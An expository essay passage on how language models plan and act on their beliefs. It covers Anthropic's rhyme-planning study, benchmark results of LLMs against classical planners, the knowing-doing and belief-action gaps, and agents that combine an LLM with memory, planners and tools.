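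Although a language model writes one token at a time, it can sometimes plan ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it finished a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, they found activations for words that could end it, including "rabbit" and "habit". The line normally ended in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It had picked the last word first and then written a line that led to it, which is goal regression on a very small scale. The main doubt is how general this is. The researchers traced the computation in a simplified substitute for the model, and reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

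Formal planning problems are a much harder test, and until recently language models did very badly on them. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems of eight kinds and checked every plan with a program. The models could reason but not use tools. The paper also tested a version of each problem with random strings in place of all the meaningful names, a change that makes no difference to an ordinary planning program.

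| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (winner of a 2023 competition) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |

GPT-3.5 had solved none. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. All of these models now have successors, so the best current scores are probably higher.

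Memory of the puzzles explains little of the result. Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure, for example naming Sokoban in its reasoning. But it never identified the other four, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with ordinary ones. In problems with blocks, the model often used the easy method of first putting every block on the table.

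The totals combine very different results on different kinds of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. The language models also used vastly more computing power than the ordinary planners, which ran on a single processor core, usually for seconds, with a limit of 30 minutes. The test accepted any valid plan, but ordinary planners still have a clear advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

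### Right beliefs, wrong actions

Pollock pointed out that a woman can conclude that she should get up and still stay in bed. Language models have a similar problem. In 2025, Thomas Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models on a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. They told the models to use a standard rule that balances trying new options against repeating good ones. The largest model worked out the rule correctly in 87% of cases. In those cases, it still chose the option that had paid best so far 58% of the time and the one that the rule recommended only 21% of the time. Schmied and colleagues called this the *knowing-doing gap* and narrowed it with reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning.

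*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap more generally, as the difference in expected value between the best action *given the agent's own beliefs* and the action the agent takes. Suppose the hospital robot is 60% sure that the box is in A but opens B. Opening B has an expected value of 4 and opening A has an expected value of 6, so the robot's gap is 2. A robot that knew where the box was would expect 10. The other 4 points of the shortfall come from the robot's uncertainty, and better reasoning about how to act on its belief would not recover them.

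One study tested gpt-oss-20b in a small maze where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and used probes to estimate its beliefs about its position, the key and the door. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap between those beliefs and the model's actions averaged 0.467 when it had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the probes read its position less accurately after the reasoning, so reasoning seems to have improved how the model acted on its beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves.

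I would not put much weight on those two numbers. To calculate them, Okcu and colleagues also had to infer the model's preferences from its actions, and inferring beliefs and desires together is a long-standing difficulty. The inferred preferences predicted only 29% of the model's immediate actions in new cases and 45% of its actions after reasoning, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. They also fitted the preferences separately for the two kinds of action, so part of the drop may come from measuring against different preferences.

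Some of Okcu and colleagues' other evidence doesn't depend on inferred preferences. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it. They also interrupted its reasoning at many points to ask about its surroundings and see which move it favoured. It changed its preferred move 682 times, but only 14 of these changes coincided with any of its answers about its surroundings changing from right to wrong or wrong to right. The model usually settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning.

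The written reasoning strongly influenced gpt-oss-20b's action. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, and it switched 62.5% of the time even if that probability was at least 95%. Changing its activations in a direction they had linked to a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random change did. In the Sokoban player, by contrast, researchers could rewrite the plan. The failure in gpt-oss-20b doesn't prove that the model makes no use of what the probes found, since another kind of change might have worked.

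In other cases, an agent acts badly because it keeps outdated beliefs about its surroundings after observing something different. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studied such agents and found that adding a correct description of the surroundings to their input markedly raised their success rates. The agents evidently could act on the right belief once they had it. But the description may also have helped by repeating the relevant facts just before the agent had to choose.

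An agent that overlooks something in its observations needs a better record of its situation, whereas one that walks into a wall it has just described needs more reasoning or different training. More reasoning is not always enough, because a model's reasoning can simply justify an answer it was already likely to give.

### Adding a memory, a planner and tools

Many language-model agents run inside an ordinary program that can store information, run code and call a planner, each of which makes up for a weakness described above. A stored belief state lets the agent use the same probabilities in every conversation, and people can read and correct it. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping one for these reasons, while leaving the updates to a model with reasoning and tools. Running code lets the agent carry out real simulations instead of inventing them. A planner searches reliably, and some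 planners are guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, which is not true of any language model.

How much a planner adds depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a system that writes out each task in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. With GPT-5.4, the system solved every problem in three of four sets and over 90% in the fourth, much better than the model did alone. GPT-5-mini improved from 77% to 92% on average. The system made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved about 97% alone.

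A person or a model also has to translate the task into a formal language that the planner can use. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models goals that video game testers had written in informal English. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The errors matter because a planner will solve a mistranslated problem as given. If a nurse asks for the medicine "by the bed" and the model specifies the wrong bed, checking the plan against the translated goal will not reveal the mistake.

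Much like OSCAR and the belief-desire-intention programs, an agent of this kind stores its beliefs and plans separately. A designer can see whether a failure came from a false belief in the memory or from a bad plan, which is very hard to see in a network's activations. But the separation is only partial, because the language model still determines which facts the agent stores, what counts as evidence, which problem the planner receives and often whether the agent follows the plan. The same network does all of this and, as Zhu explains, needs no separate models for predicting and acting.

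Keeping beliefs in a separate record doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on them, either. Suppose the hospital robot's memory lists a probability of 0.6 for cupboard A. If the surrounding program calculates from this that A is worth 6 and B is worth 4, and opens the cupboard with the higher value, the action has to match the belief. But if the program only shows the record to a language model and lets it choose, the model can still open B.

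To let the program choose, the designer must write down the robot's goals and the effects of its actions as well as its beliefs, which brings back the problems of STRIPS. The robot will carry the box to the bedside with the patient's chart still taped to it, unless someone anticipated that a chart might be there. A robot that uses a language model to process a description of the camera image might detect the chart and check with a nurse.
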